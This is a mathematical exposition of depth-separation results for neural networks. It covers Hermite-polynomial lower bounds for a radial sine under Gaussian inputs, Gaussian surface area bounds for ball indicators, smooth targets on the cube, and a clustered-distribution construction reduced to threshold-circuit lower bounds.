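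The proof approximates the first layer's activations by short sums of waves and the second layer's by polynomials. Raising a sum of $p$ waves to the power $q$ gives at most $p^q$ waves, each of which is a single neuron with a sine activation. The power $q$ depends only on the accuracy, so the width stays polynomial in $p$. The theorem does not apply to the example above, both because its inputs are unbounded and because its weights grow like $d^2$.

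## Radial functions under the standard Gaussian

Eldan and Shamir's tube argument does not work for Gaussian inputs. The square root of a Gaussian density has a Gaussian Fourier transform, which is nowhere zero, so each neuron's tube would fill the whole of frequency space. Venturi and colleagues describe this obstacle for any distribution that concentrates quickly, and they left open whether lower bounds like theirs require slowly decaying tails. In October 2026, Bortolotto and colleagues showed that they do not, at least for networks with bounded weights. Their proof follows the strategy of *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, but the inputs have $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates and the target is the radial function

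$$F(x)=\sin\big(4\pi\sqrt d\,\|x\|^2\big).$$

The squared length $\|x\|^2$ of a Gaussian input has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. The sine completes a period whenever $\|x\|^2$ grows by $1/(2\sqrt d)$, so one standard deviation covers about $2.8d$ periods. At $d=100$, the standard deviation is about 14.1 and the period is 0.05, so one standard deviation covers about 280 periods. A typical input has length 10, and increasing that length by 0.0025 takes the target through a full period.

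By the theorem, a depth-2 network needs width of order $2^{d/4}/M$ to bring the mean squared error below a certain constant, where $M$ is an upper bound on the root mean square of each neuron's output. A depth-3 network achieves root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ with width of order $d^{5/2}(d+\log(1/\varepsilon))/\varepsilon$.

### Hermite polynomials

Hermite polynomials do for the Gaussian what Legendre polynomials do for the sphere. They start with $h_0=1$ and $h_1(t)=t$ and continue by the rule

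$$h_{n+1}(t)=t\,h_n(t)-n\,h_{n-1}(t),$$

so $h_2(t)=t^2-1$ and $h_3(t)=t^3-3t$. Under the one-dimensional standard Gaussian, Hermite polynomials of different degrees are orthogonal, and $h_n$ has mean square $n!$.

In $d$ dimensions, the building blocks are the products $h_{\alpha_1}(x_1)\cdots h_{\alpha_d}(x_d)$, each of degree $\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_d$. Every function with a finite mean square is a sum of parts, one for each degree, and its mean square is the sum of the parts' mean squares. For example, $\|x\|^2=d+\sum_i(x_i^2-1)$ has a part of degree 0 and a part of degree 2.

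For any unit vector $v$, the function $h_n(\langle v,x\rangle)$ lies entirely in degree $n$. The degree-$n$ part of a neuron $g(\langle v,x\rangle)$ is therefore a multiple of $h_n(\langle v,x\rangle)$, whatever its activation and bias. The overlap between two such functions depends only on the angle between their directions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_n(\langle v,x\rangle)\,h_n(\langle v',x\rangle)\big]=n!\,\langle v,v'\rangle^n.$$

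### Averaging a neuron over rotations

Rotating $x$ changes neither the target nor the Gaussian distribution. The correlation between the target and a neuron therefore stays the same if we replace the neuron by its average over all rotations. In degree $n$, this average turns $h_n(\langle v,x\rangle)$ into

$$R_n(x)=\mathbb{E}_V\big[h_n(\langle V,x\rangle)\big],$$

where $V$ is a random point on the unit sphere. By the overlap formula, $R_n$ has mean square $n!\,K_n$, with $K_n=\mathbb{E}[V_1^n]$. Averaging thus shrinks the root mean square of the neuron's degree-$n$ part by a factor of $\sqrt{K_n}$. For odd $n$ everything cancels and $K_n=0$. For even $n$,

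$$K_n=\frac{1\cdot3\cdot5\cdots(n-1)}{d\,(d+2)\cdots(d+n-2)}.$$

At $d=100$, $\sqrt{K_2}$ is 0.1 and $\sqrt{K_4}$ is 0.017. The factor keeps falling for larger even $n$, because a high power of $\langle V,x\rangle$ is large only for the rare directions close to $x$ or $-x$.

Let $A$ be the root mean square of the part of a radial target $F$ with degree $n_0$ or more, where $n_0$ is even. Write the network as $G=g_1+\dots+g_r$. Expanding the square, as in the proof for spheres, gives

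$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F-G)^2\big]\;\ge\;A^2-2A\sqrt{K_{n_0}}\sum_{j=1}^r\|g_j\|.$$

If every neuron's root mean square $\|g_j\|$ is at most $M$, then reaching a squared error of $A^2/2$ requires

$$r\;\ge\;\frac{A}{4M\sqrt{K_{n_0}}}.$$

This is Theorem 1.1 of the paper. It gives an exponential bound when the target has a substantial part in degrees proportional to $d$.

For the sine, Bortolotto and colleagues take $n_0=d$ and use the estimate $K_d\le2^{-d/2}$, which leads to the $2^{d/4}$ in their theorem. At $n=d$, however, the product formula simplifies to exactly

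$$K_d=2^{1-d}.$$

For $d=4$, it gives $3/(4\cdot6)=1/8$. The same proof therefore gives a lower bound of order $2^{d/2}/M$, the square of the stated growth rate.

### A test by polynomial approximation

To use the theorem, we need to know how much of a target lies in high degrees. For a radial function, this question reduces to one variable, because the function's low-degree part is also radial, and a radial polynomial is a polynomial in $\|x\|^2$ of half the degree. Suppose that $F(x)=\phi(\|x\|^2/d)$, and that every polynomial of degree below $n_0/2$ approximates $\phi$ with mean squared error at least $a^2$ under the distribution of $\|x\|^2/d$. Then $A\ge a$, so a squared error of $a^2/2$ requires at least $a/(4M\sqrt{K_{n_0}})$ neurons. This criterion is Corollary 1.2 of the paper.

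The sine meets the criterion by the same half-wave counting argument that applies to Daniely's sine. At $d=100$ there are 800 half-waves between $\|x\|^2=90$ and $\|x\|^2=110$, and a polynomial of degree below 50 has the wrong sign throughout at least 350 of them. The density of $\|x\|^2$ on this range is at least 0.020, so each half-wave has probability at least about 0.0005, and the total error is at least 0.088.

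Reaching a squared error of 0.044 therefore takes at least $5.9\times10^{13}/M$ neurons. If every bias, output weight and first-layer weight vector has size at most 100, then $M$ is at most about 14,000 for ReLU neurons, and the bound is 4 billion neurons. The paper's looser estimate for $K_d$ would give a bound of fewer than 200 neurons.

The choice $n_0=d$ is also convenient rather than optimal. With $n_0=4d$, the same count of half-waves rules out only squared errors below 0.025, but the required width at $d=100$ rises above $10^{21}$.

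### Large weights that cancel

As on the product of spheres, the correlation bound does not rule out a narrow network whose neurons have enormous outputs that nearly cancel. A rank argument, which Bortolotto and colleagues do not use, rules out such networks too.

For even $n$, we represent the function $h_n(\langle v,x\rangle)$ by the array of $d^n$ products $v_{i_1}v_{i_2}\cdots v_{i_n}$. By the overlap formula, the inner product of two such arrays equals the overlap of the two functions, up to a factor of $n!$. We arrange each array as a square matrix with $d^{n/2}$ rows, where the first half of the indices gives the row and the second half gives the column. A single neuron gives a matrix of rank 1, so a sum of $r$ neurons gives a matrix of rank at most $r$, however large their weights.

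The target's matrix is a multiple of the average of these rank-1 matrices over all directions. That average has squared size $K_n$, but none of its eigenvalues exceeds $\mathbb{E}|V_1|^{n/2}$, so a matrix of rank $r$ can match only a small share of it. The share that each neuron can add falls as $n$ grows. Summing over the degrees from $n_0$ upwards gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F-G)^2\big]\;\ge\;A^2\left(1-r\,\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}|V_1|^{n_0/2}\big)^2}{K_{n_0}}\right)$$

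for every depth-2 network of width $r$, with no condition on the weights. At $d=n_0=100$, halving the high-degree error takes about 77 billion neurons. With $n_0=d$, the required width grows roughly like $2^{0.38d}$.

### The depth-3 network and the formal proof

As in Daniely's construction, the first hidden layer approximates squares and the second applies the sine to their sum. Here the approximation of each $x_i^2$ is constant for $|x_i| > R$, and the network's output stays between −1 and 1.

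The network is accurate only for inputs of length up to $R$, but Gaussian tails are so light that $R$ can be small. With

$$R^2=2d\ln2+8\ln(4/\varepsilon),$$

an input is longer than $R$ with probability at most $\varepsilon^2/16$. The target and the network then differ by at most 2, so these inputs add at most $\varepsilon^2/4$ to the squared error. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $R$ is about 13.

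The paper's construction uses 140 billion neurons in this example, more than the 77 billion in the lower bound for depth 2. Most of them are unnecessary, because the construction allows for an error of $4R^2/K$ in approximating $x_i^2$, while the error with $K$ pieces between 0 and $R$ is at most $R^2/(4K^2)$. Using the smaller bound reduces the width to about 3.4 million, so depth 3 has a clear advantage even at $d=100$.

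Bortolotto and colleagues also compare the two depths when both have the same limit on parameter size, of order $d+\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For small $\varepsilon$, the depth-2 network then needs width of order at least $2^{d/4}/(d+\log(1/\varepsilon))^2$. With help from the language models Claude Fable and GPT Sol, they formalised all their theorems and lemmas in Lean 4, software that checks every logical step of a proof.

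### The indicator of a ball

The sine oscillates hundreds of times across the typical range of $\|x\|^2$, whereas the indicator of a ball jumps only once. Safran and Shamir, and later Safran and Lee, found such indicators hard for depth-2 networks to approximate with squared error below order $1/d^4$ under heavy-tailed distributions. Under the standard Gaussian, whether they are hard depends first on the radius.

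A ball of radius 1 around the origin in 100 dimensions has Gaussian probability of about $2\times10^{-80}$, so the zero function approximates its indicator almost perfectly. A ball of radius 12 contains all but about 0.3% of the inputs, so the constant 1 approximates its indicator well. A constant is a poor approximation only when the radius is close to $\sqrt d$, where the ball contains about half of the inputs.

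The ramp argument from the previous section is not enough for the standard Gaussian, because it assumed inputs whose lengths spread over a constant fraction of the radius. The length of a Gaussian input has a standard deviation of only 0.7 around $\sqrt d$. After we rescale the inputs to roughly unit length, a narrow enough ramp has steepness of order $\sqrt d$, but the theorem of Safran and colleagues (2019) on radial functions guarantees polynomial width only for constant steepness.

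Hermite polynomials give an answer through the Gaussian surface area. For a set, this is the probability that a Gaussian input $x$ lies outside the set but within distance $\delta$ of it, divided by $\delta$, in the limit as $\delta$ goes to zero. For a ball around the origin, it equals the density of $\|x\|$ at the ball's radius. When the radius is $\sqrt d$, it is 0.563 for $d=100$ and approaches $1/\sqrt\pi\approx0.564$ as $d$ grows. Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio (2008) proved in *Learning Geometric Concepts via Gaussian Surface Area* that no ball has a Gaussian surface area above 1, whatever its centre, radius or dimension.

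A small surface area $\Gamma$ limits the high-degree part of the indicator. Draw a Gaussian input $x$ and a slightly perturbed copy

$$y=(1-\delta)x+\sqrt{2\delta-\delta^2}\,z,$$

where $z$ is an independent Gaussian vector. The two can land on opposite sides of the boundary only if it passes between them. A theorem of Ledoux and Pisier, which Klivans and colleagues build on, implies that this happens with probability at most $1.26\sqrt\delta\,\Gamma$.

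The same probability has an exact expression in terms of degrees. Take the version of the indicator that equals 1 inside the set and −1 outside, and let $W_n$ be the mean square of its degree-$n$ part. The correlation between the values of this part at $x$ and at $y$ is $(1-\delta)^n$, so

$$\Pr(\text{opposite sides})=\frac12\sum_n\big(1-(1-\delta)^n\big)\,W_n.$$

With $\delta=1/k$, the factor in front of $W_n$ is at least $1-1/e\approx0.63$ for every degree $n\ge k$. Combining the two facts gives

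$$\sum_{n\ge k}W_n\;\le\;\frac{4\,\Gamma}{\sqrt k}.$$

Klivans and colleagues state this with 5 in place of 4. For an indicator with values 0 and 1, the squared errors are a quarter as large, so the part of degree $k$ or more is at most $\Gamma/\sqrt k$. For a ball it is at most $1/\sqrt k$ in any dimension, so a polynomial whose degree depends only on the desired accuracy is enough.

Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, showed that a degree of order $\Gamma^2\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ suffices for mean absolute error $\varepsilon$. The earlier argument needed a degree of order $\Gamma^2/\varepsilon^4$.

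### From a polynomial to a depth-2 network

It remains to turn a low-degree polynomial into a small depth-2 network. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) does this by way of one-variable polynomials along different directions, which neurons can then approximate. For degree $k$ in $d$ variables, the relevant number of directions is

$$\binom{d+k-1}{k},$$

which is polynomial in $d$ for fixed $k$.

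The coefficients must not be too large either, because they multiply the error of each one-variable approximation. *Expressivity and Approximation Properties of Deep Neural Networks with ReLU$^k$ Activation* (2023) gives an explicit formula for any product of $n$ coordinates as a combination of $n$-th powers of linear functions. Since such a product involves at most $n$ different coordinates, the number of terms and the size of their coefficients depend only on $n$. A depth-2 network of polynomial width can therefore approximate the ball's indicator under the standard Gaussian to any constant accuracy.

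For the ball of radius $\sqrt d$, we can estimate the high-degree part more precisely. The standardised squared length

$$s=\frac{\|x\|^2-d}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

is nearly Gaussian when $d$ is large, and the indicator is a step at $s=0$, whose Hermite coefficients have a simple formula. The part of degree $k$ or more is then about $0.18/\sqrt k$, roughly a third of what the surface-area bound allows.

The best constant approximation has squared error 0.25. A polynomial of degree 2, which is a constant minus a multiple of $\|x\|^2$, lowers it to 0.091. This polynomial is a sum of one-variable functions, so about ten neurons per coordinate are enough, or 1,000 neurons at $d=100$. Lowering the error to 0.065 requires a polynomial of degree 6, which has a term $x_i^2x_j^2x_l^2$ for every triple of coordinates, or 161,700 such terms at $d=100$. In general, reaching squared error $\varepsilon$ this way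 requires a degree of about $0.03/\varepsilon^2$, so the exponent of $d$ in the width grows quickly as the error shrinks.

The ball's indicator becomes hard to approximate at depth 2 if the allowed error shrinks as $d$ grows. The estimate $0.18/\sqrt k$ remains accurate at $k=d$, so the part of degree $d$ or more has mean square of about $0.18/\sqrt d$. By the rank bound, a squared error below about $0.09/\sqrt d$ requires exponential width at depth 2. At $d=100$, 1,000 neurons achieve an error close to 0.09, while an error of 0.009 requires tens of billions. A depth-3 network like Safran and Shamir's needs only width polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The ball's indicator therefore separates the two depths under the Gaussian, but not at constant accuracy. The separation appears at an error of order $1/\sqrt d$, a much milder requirement than the $1/d^4$ in the heavy-tailed results.

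Surface area gives similar guarantees for other sets. Half-spaces have surface area at most 0.4, and intersections of $m$ half-spaces have at most about $\sqrt{2\ln m}+2$. Any convex set has surface area at most $4d^{1/4}$, so a polynomial of degree of order $\sqrt d$ achieves constant accuracy, and the required width is at most $2^{O(\sqrt d\log d)}$. Convex sets therefore cannot give a separation fully exponential in $d$ at constant accuracy. The set where the sine target is positive has a larger surface area, about $8d$, because its boundary spheres are about $1/(8d)$ apart.

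### The radial sine under other distributions

On a sphere around the origin, $\|x\|^2$ is constant and so is the target. The same holds on the corners $\{-1,1\}^d$, where $\|x\|^2=d$. A single neuron that outputs a constant matches the target exactly in both cases.

All of the radial sine's variation under the Gaussian comes from small fluctuations in the input's length, which are absent on the sphere. The two distributions are otherwise similar when $d$ is large, because a Gaussian vector has a uniform direction and a length close to $\sqrt d$. Klivans and colleagues describe learning under them as essentially equivalent for large $d$, which is true for targets such as half-spaces but not for the radial sine.

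On the corners $\{0,1\}^d$, each $x_i^2$ equals $x_i$, so $\|x\|^2$ is the number of ones. The target is then a ridge function along the direction $(1,\dots,1)$ with at most $d+1$ different values, and $d+1$ neurons can match it exactly. When $\sqrt d$ is a whole number, the target is zero at every corner.

The scale of the Gaussian also matters. If we divide the inputs by $\sqrt d$ but keep the target's formula, one standard deviation of the squared length covers about 2.8 periods in every dimension, instead of $2.8d$. A polynomial of fixed degree then gives constant accuracy in every dimension, so polynomial width is enough at depth 2. But the degree is in the hundreds, so this width is far too large to be practical.

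On the solid cube $[-1,1]^d$, the squared length does vary, with a standard deviation of about $0.3\sqrt d$, which covers about 60 periods at $d=100$. However, the rotation argument no longer applies. Rotating the cube gives a different cube, so averaging a neuron over rotations can change its correlation with the target.

The independence of the coordinates provides another argument. Let $a=4\pi\sqrt d$. The target is the imaginary part of $e^{ia\|x\|^2}$, which is a product of one factor for each coordinate. Its average against a wave $e^{i\langle w,x\rangle}$ is therefore also a product, with factors

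$$\frac12\int_{-1}^{1}e^{i(at^2+w_jt)}\,dt.$$

The phase $at^2$ changes so fast that contributions from most of the interval cancel, and each factor is at most $0.34\,d^{-1/4}$ in absolute value for any $w_j$. At $d=100$, the correlation between the target and any wave is therefore below $10^{-96}$.

Before its output weight is applied, a ReLU neuron whose input stays between $-T$ and $T$ is a sum of waves with total amplitude at most $T$, so its correlation with the target is also tiny. On the solid cube in 100 dimensions, a depth-2 network whose biases, output weights and first-layer weight vectors have size at most 100 needs more than $10^{90}$ neurons to achieve a squared error of 1/4. The depth-3 network from the Gaussian theorem remains accurate on the cube, because every point there has length at most $\sqrt d$, which is less than $R$.

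The radial sine therefore separates depths 2 and 3 on the solid cube too, at constant accuracy and with an exponential limit on the weights. This is consistent with the theorem of Hsu, Sanford and colleagues that every function of steepness 1 is easy to approximate under the same distribution, because the sine's steepness reaches order $d$ on the cube.

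## Smooth targets: easy under the uniform cube, hard under clustered inputs

The exponential lower bounds in the last three sections all involve a steepness, an accuracy or an input radius that changes with $d$. Safran and colleagues (2019) asked whether depth 3 can beat depth 2 by more than a polynomial factor when all three stay constant. The answer depends on the input distribution. Every target of constant steepness is easy at depth 2 under the uniform distribution on the solid cube, but some are exponentially hard under a distribution clustered around exponentially many points of the unit ball.

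### Trading radius, steepness and accuracy

Suppose the inputs have length at most $r$, the target has steepness $L$, and narrow depth-2 networks cannot reach root-mean-square error $\delta$. Recall that rescaling the target or the inputs trades these quantities against one another. A network can absorb the rescaling in its weights, so the required width stays the same, although any limit on the weights has to change too. Rescaling does not affect the ratio

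$$s=\frac{rL}{\delta}.$$

The target differs from its value at the origin by at most $rL$, so $s$ compares the largest possible variation with the error $\delta$ that the theorem rules out. If $s$ is below 1, a constant function has error below $\delta$, and no lower bound can hold.

The table gives $s$ for the earlier hard targets. Some of the distributions are unbounded, so $r$ is the typical length of an input. For Telgarsky's sawtooth, only the first coordinate matters.

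| Target | Typical input length | Steepness | Error $\delta$ | Ratio $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telgarsky's sawtooth, $K$ compositions | 1 | $2^K$ | constant | order $2^K$ |
| Eldan and Shamir's shells | order $\sqrt d$ | at least order $d^{3/2}$ | constant | at least order $d^2$ |
| Cone of Safran and colleagues (2019) | constant | 1 | order $1/d^6$ | order $d^6$ |
| Daniely's sine | $\sqrt2$ | order $d^3$ | constant | order $d^3$ |
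| Layer of ReLUs of Venturi and colleagues | order $\sqrt d$ | order $d^{5/2}$ | constant | order $d^3$ |
| Radial sine of Bortolotto and colleagues | $\sqrt d$ | order $d$ | constant | order $d^{3/2}$ |
| Depth hierarchy of Safran | exponential in $d$ | 1 | constant | exponential in $d$ |

The sawtooth's ratio grows with the number of compositions, and all the other ratios grow with $d$. At $d=100$, the product $rL$ is about 25,000 for the radial sine and 6.3 million for Daniely's sine.

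### Radial targets

Under any distribution on the unit ball, no radial target can give an exponential separation when all three scales are constant, because of the depth-2 approximation of Safran and colleagues (2019). For a target of steepness 1 and uniform error $\varepsilon$, its width is at most

$$\exp\big(O(\varepsilon^{-9}\log(d/\varepsilon))\big).$$

For fixed $\varepsilon$ this is a power of $d$, but the exponent is of order $\varepsilon^{-9}$, which is on the order of a billion at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Venturi and colleagues later reduced the exponent to order $\varepsilon^{-5}$, which is still on the order of 100,000. So the theorem rules out exponential growth in $d$, but the network it gives is too large to build.

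The construction starts with neurons whose activation is the exponential function. The average of $e^{\langle w,x\rangle}$ over all unit vectors $w$ depends only on the length $z=\|x\|$, and equals

$$F_d(z)=1+\frac{z^2}{2d}+\frac{z^4}{8d(d+2)}+\cdots$$

In any dimension, an average of exponentials over $36/\eta^2$ suitably chosen directions approximates $F_d$ to within $\eta$ on the whole ball. Such directions exist because random ones work with positive probability. Each exponential is a function of one variable, so on the order of $1/\eta$ ReLU neurons can replace it.

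However, $F_d$ is almost flat. At $d=100$, it rises by only 0.005 from the centre of the ball to the edge. To recover $\|x\|^2$, we shrink the input by a small factor $c$, subtract 1 and rescale:

$$\frac{2d}{c^2}\big(F_d(cz)-1\big)=z^2+\frac{c^2z^4}{4(d+2)}+\cdots$$

The unwanted terms vanish as $c$ shrinks, but the factor $2d/c^2$ magnifies the network's error, so the network must approximate $F_d$ more accurately. Higher powers require several copies. For example, the $z^2$ terms cancel in $F_d(2cz)-4F_d(cz)$, which leaves a constant, a multiple of $z^4$ and smaller terms. In general, $n$ copies isolate $\|x\|^{2n}$, and for each fixed $n$ the magnification is only polynomial in $d$.

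The last step approximates the radial function by a polynomial in $\|x\|^2$. Its degree is of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ and does not depend on $d$, because the problem now has only one variable. A sum of depth-2 networks is a depth-2 network, so the whole approximation has depth 2.

If the dimension is fixed instead, the width can be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Safran and colleagues (2019) blur the target with Gaussian noise of root-mean-square length $\varepsilon/2$, which changes a function of steepness 1 by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The blurred function has a rapidly decaying Fourier transform, so the theorem of Klusowski and Barron gives a depth-2 network of width $\exp(O(d\log(1/\varepsilon)))$ that approximates it.

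### Why the width cannot be polynomial in both

The width cannot be polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ together. One proof turns Daniely's inner-product sine into a radial function. For unit vectors $x$ and $x'$,

$$\left\|\frac{x+x'}2\right\|^2=\frac{1+\langle x,x'\rangle}2,$$

so

$$\sin\left(2\pi d^3\left\|\frac{x+x'}2\right\|^2\right)=(-1)^d\sin\big(\pi d^3\langle x,x'\rangle\big).$$

If a depth-2 network $N$ approximates $\sin(2\pi d^3\|u\|^2)$ on the unit ball, then $N((x+x')/2)$ approximates Daniely's target up to a sign. $N((x+x')/2)$ is also a depth-2 network of the same width, because each first-layer neuron can apply half its original weights to $x$ and half to $x'$. Therefore, a depth-2 network with at most exponentially large weights needs width $2^{\Omega(d\log d)}$ to approximate the radial sine.

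Safran and colleagues (2019) state this for uniform error, but the same substitution also works for Daniely's bound on the average error. The relevant distribution is that of the midpoint $(x+x')/2$. The midpoint's direction is uniform, and at $d=100$ its length is between 0.64 and 0.78 about 95% of the time.

Dividing the radial sine by $2\pi d^3$ reduces its steepness to at most 2. At $d=100$, its values never exceed $1.6\times10^{-7}$, so the zero function is an excellent approximation by most standards. The theorem rules out narrow networks only at a uniform error of about $4\times10^{-11}$. This is consistent with polynomial width being enough at constant accuracy, because $1/\varepsilon$ is a large power of $d$ here.

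### Smooth targets on the solid cube

Hsu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the target is radial, but fixed the distribution. Under the uniform distribution on $[-1,1]^d$, a depth-2 network can approximate any target of steepness $L$ to root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ with width

$$\exp\left(O\left(\min\left\{\frac{L^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\Big(\frac{d\varepsilon^2}{L^2}+2\Big),\;d\log\Big(\frac{L^2}{\varepsilon^2d}+2\Big)\right\}\right)\right).$$

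This is polynomial in $d$ when $L/\varepsilon$ is constant, by the first expression, and polynomial in $L/\varepsilon$ when $d$ is constant, by the second. The corners of the cube are at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin, so the theorem covers targets whose ratio $s$ grows like $\sqrt d$.

The proof writes the target as a sum of waves. Suppose first that the target takes equal values at opposite points of opposite faces. The waves are then sines and cosines of $\pi\langle K,x\rangle$, where $K$ is a vector of whole numbers. Let $\alpha_K$ be the coefficient of the wave with frequency vector $K$, when each wave has mean square 1. Differentiating a wave multiplies its size by $\pi\|K\|$, so

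$$\pi^2\sum_K\|K\|^2\alpha_K^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\le L^2.$$

The waves with $\|K\|>k$ therefore have total mean square at most $L^2/(\pi^2k^2)$. If the target's values on opposite faces of the cube don't match, reflecting it into a larger cube halves the frequencies and raises the bound to $4L^2/(\pi^2k^2)$. In both cases, $k$ can be a constant multiple of $L/\varepsilon$, and the constant doesn't depend on the dimension.

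Each remaining wave is a ridge function, which a modest number of neurons can approximate, so the width needed depends on how many waves remain. An integer vector of length at most $k$ has at most $k^2$ nonzero entries. For fixed $k$, the number of such vectors grows only polynomially with $d$, like $d^{k^2}$ when $k^2$ is a whole number. The number grows quickly with $k$. In 100 dimensions, there are 201 vectors of length at most 1, 20,001 of length at most $\sqrt2$ and about 64 million of length at most 2.

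The growth is polynomial only when $d$ is well above $L^2/\varepsilon^2$. At $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d=100$, the two expressions in the minimum are equal, and the guaranteed width is still exponential in a multiple of 110. The formula also implies that a target can need exponential width at constant accuracy on the cube only if $L$ grows at least like $\sqrt d$.

Hsu and colleagues draw the first-layer weights and biases at random, without using the target, and fit only the output weights. They prove a matching lower bound for networks of this kind, but it does not apply to depth-2 networks in general. One of their hard targets is a multiple of $\sin(\pi(x_1+\dots+x_\ell))$, which depends on a single projection of the input. With $d=100$, $\ell=10$ and an error of a quarter of the target's root mean square, their bound requires about 4 trillion random neurons. About twenty neurons are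 enough if the first-layer weights can be chosen to suit the target.

### Smooth functions are nearly constant on the ball

The identity for the waves also limits how much a smooth function can vary. On the solid cube, a target of steepness $L$ has variance at most $4L^2/\pi^2\approx0.41L^2$, whatever the dimension $d$. For example, $(x_1+\dots+x_d)/\sqrt d$ has steepness 1 and ranges from $-\sqrt d$ to $\sqrt d$, but its variance is only 1/3. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

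Shrinking the cube to fit inside the unit ball divides this bound by $d$. The uniform distribution on the ball itself behaves in the same way. A uniform point in the $d$-dimensional unit ball has the same distribution as the first $d$ coordinates of a uniform point on the unit sphere in $d+2$ dimensions. On that sphere, a function of steepness $L$ has variance at most $L^2/(d+1)$, so on the ball

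$$\operatorname{Var}(f)\le\frac{L^2}{d+1}.$$

At $d=100$ and $L=1$, a constant function therefore approximates any target with a mean squared error below 0.01. For any fixed accuracy and steepness, a constant function is enough once $d$ is large, so the uniform distribution on the ball cannot give a depth separation.

Geometrically, the same fact means that any set with half of the ball's volume is within a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$ of almost every other point in the ball. A smooth function that is 0 on such a set can therefore reach 1 on only a tiny part of the rest. This constraint doesn't apply to a distribution whose probability is split into two halves with empty space between them.

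### A clustered distribution and its target

Safran and colleagues (2024) built such a distribution from the Boolean cube. They started with the inner product modulo 2 of two strings of $d$ bits, which is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. To fit the inputs inside the unit ball, they scaled the bits to 0 and $1/(4\sqrt d)$. Flipping a single bit can change the answer, so any function that matches these values on the scaled corners must have a slope of at least $4\sqrt d$ somewhere.

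To move the corners apart, they add $2d$ further coordinates and use them to give each of the $2^{2d}$ corners its own tag, a point in a ball of radius 0.8 at least 0.4 from every other tag. The ball has room for this many tags. If points at least 0.4 apart are added until no more fit, balls of radius 0.4 around them cover the larger ball, so by volume there must be at least $(0.8/0.4)^{2d}=2^{2d}$ points.

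The input $(z,x,y)$ has $4d$ coordinates. Each sample is one of the $2^{2d}$ tagged corners, chosen uniformly, plus a uniform offset between 0 and $1/(12\sqrt d)$ in every coordinate. The target is the inner product modulo 2 of $x$ and $y$ after rounding their coordinates to the nearest bits, and it does not depend on the tag $z$. It is constant on each cluster, and different clusters are at least 0.28 apart, so its Lipschitz constant on the clusters is at most about 3.6. A classical theorem extends it to the whole ball with the same Lipschitz constant.

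For every depth-2 network with weights of size at most $C$, the mean squared error exceeds 1/400 unless the width is at least

$$\frac{\exp(\Omega(d))}{\operatorname{poly}(C)}.$$

The ratio $s$ is about 71 in every dimension. The theorem covers ReLUs, threshold units and sigmoids.

A small depth-3 ReLU network computes the target exactly on all the clusters. Let $u_i=3\sqrt d\,x_i$ and $v_i=3\sqrt d\,y_i$. Each of these lies between 0 and 1/4 if the bit is 0, and between 3/4 and 1 if it is 1. The difference

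$$\max(0,4u_i+4v_i-5)-\max(0,4u_i+4v_i-6)$$

is therefore 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding these differences counts the positions where both strings have a 1. The second hidden layer applies a zigzag that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd numbers. With $d=100$, there are 400 inputs, and the network needs 200 neurons in the first hidden layer and about 100 in the second.

### What the clusters preserve

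Under the clustered distribution, the target is 0 on about half of the inputs and 1 on the rest, so its variance is close to 1/4 in every dimension $d$. Under the uniform distribution on the ball, the variance of the target's smooth extension is at most about 0.03 at $d=100$ and tends to zero as $d$ grows. At $d=100$, the clusters fill only about $10^{-496}$ of the ball's volume, so a network could be wrong on all of them without noticeably changing its average error over the ball.

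The proof for the solid cube fails here because it uses the target's average squared slope to bound the target's high-frequency part. The slope is zero on every cluster, but the target still varies between clusters, changing only in the gaps, where the distribution has no probability. The clusters thus preserve the variation of the Boolean function, while the tags keep the steepness constant.

Venturi and colleagues asked whether their polynomial-width result for deep networks with bounded weights extends to every target of constant steepness that a polynomial-size network can compute. The clustered target is a counterexample, at least for depth-2 networks with polynomially bounded weights. Their theorem does not apply to the depth-3 network above because its weights grow with $d$. That network does not use the tags and has to change its output within gaps of order $1/\sqrt d$ between the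 two values of a bit, so between clusters it is much steeper than the target.

### From a depth-2 network to a threshold circuit

The proof of the lower bound assumes that a narrow depth-2 network approximates the target well, then converts that network into a Boolean circuit that is known not to exist. The first step removes the offsets. Since the network's error is small on average over all offsets, it is small for some fixed offset. Absorbing this offset into the biases gives a network with nearly the same error on the tagged corners.

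The tags are more of a problem, because each one identifies its corner and so reveals the answer. Safran and colleagues (2024) therefore assign tags to corners at random. A narrow network with bounded weights has too little capacity to fit a random assignment of exponentially many tags, so its average error on the assigned pairs is almost the same as on all possible pairs of tags and corners. For some fixed tag, the network is then accurate on nearly all corners, and substituting that tag gives a depth-2 network that approximates the Boolean function with mean squared error at most 1/398.

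Such a network can be off by 1/2 or more on at most 4/398 of the corners, or about 1%. Rounding its output therefore gives the correct bit on at least about 99% of the corners, but the circuit theorem is about computing a function correctly on all of them.

Random self-reducibility closes this gap. It is the property that any instance of a problem can be converted into random instances whose answers reveal the original answer. For any bit strings $x'$ and $y'$, with all additions modulo 2,

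$$\langle x,y\rangle=\langle x+x',y+y'\rangle+\langle x',y'\rangle+\langle x+x',y'\rangle+\langle x',y+y'\rangle.$$

The right-hand side is the inner product of two strings of length $4d$, which look much more random than $x$ and $y$ when $x'$ and $y'$ are random. The proof then appends random bits that leave the answer unchanged and shuffles the positions. Even if $x$ and $y$ are all zeros, the new input is close enough to uniform that the error of a network for the longer problem is only a constant factor larger than on uniform inputs.

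Once the random choices are fixed, each new bit is a constant, an old bit or the negation of an old bit. The first-layer weights and biases can absorb these operations, so the depth does not increase. Averaging polynomially many randomised copies and rounding the result makes an error so unlikely that some fixed set of random choices works for all $2^{2d}$ inputs.

Finally, the proof replaces each neuron by a group of threshold units and adds a threshold at the output. This gives a depth-2 threshold circuit with bounded weights that computes the inner product modulo 2 exactly. Hajnal, Maass and colleagues proved in 1993 that any such circuit has exponential width, so the original network must also be exponentially wide.

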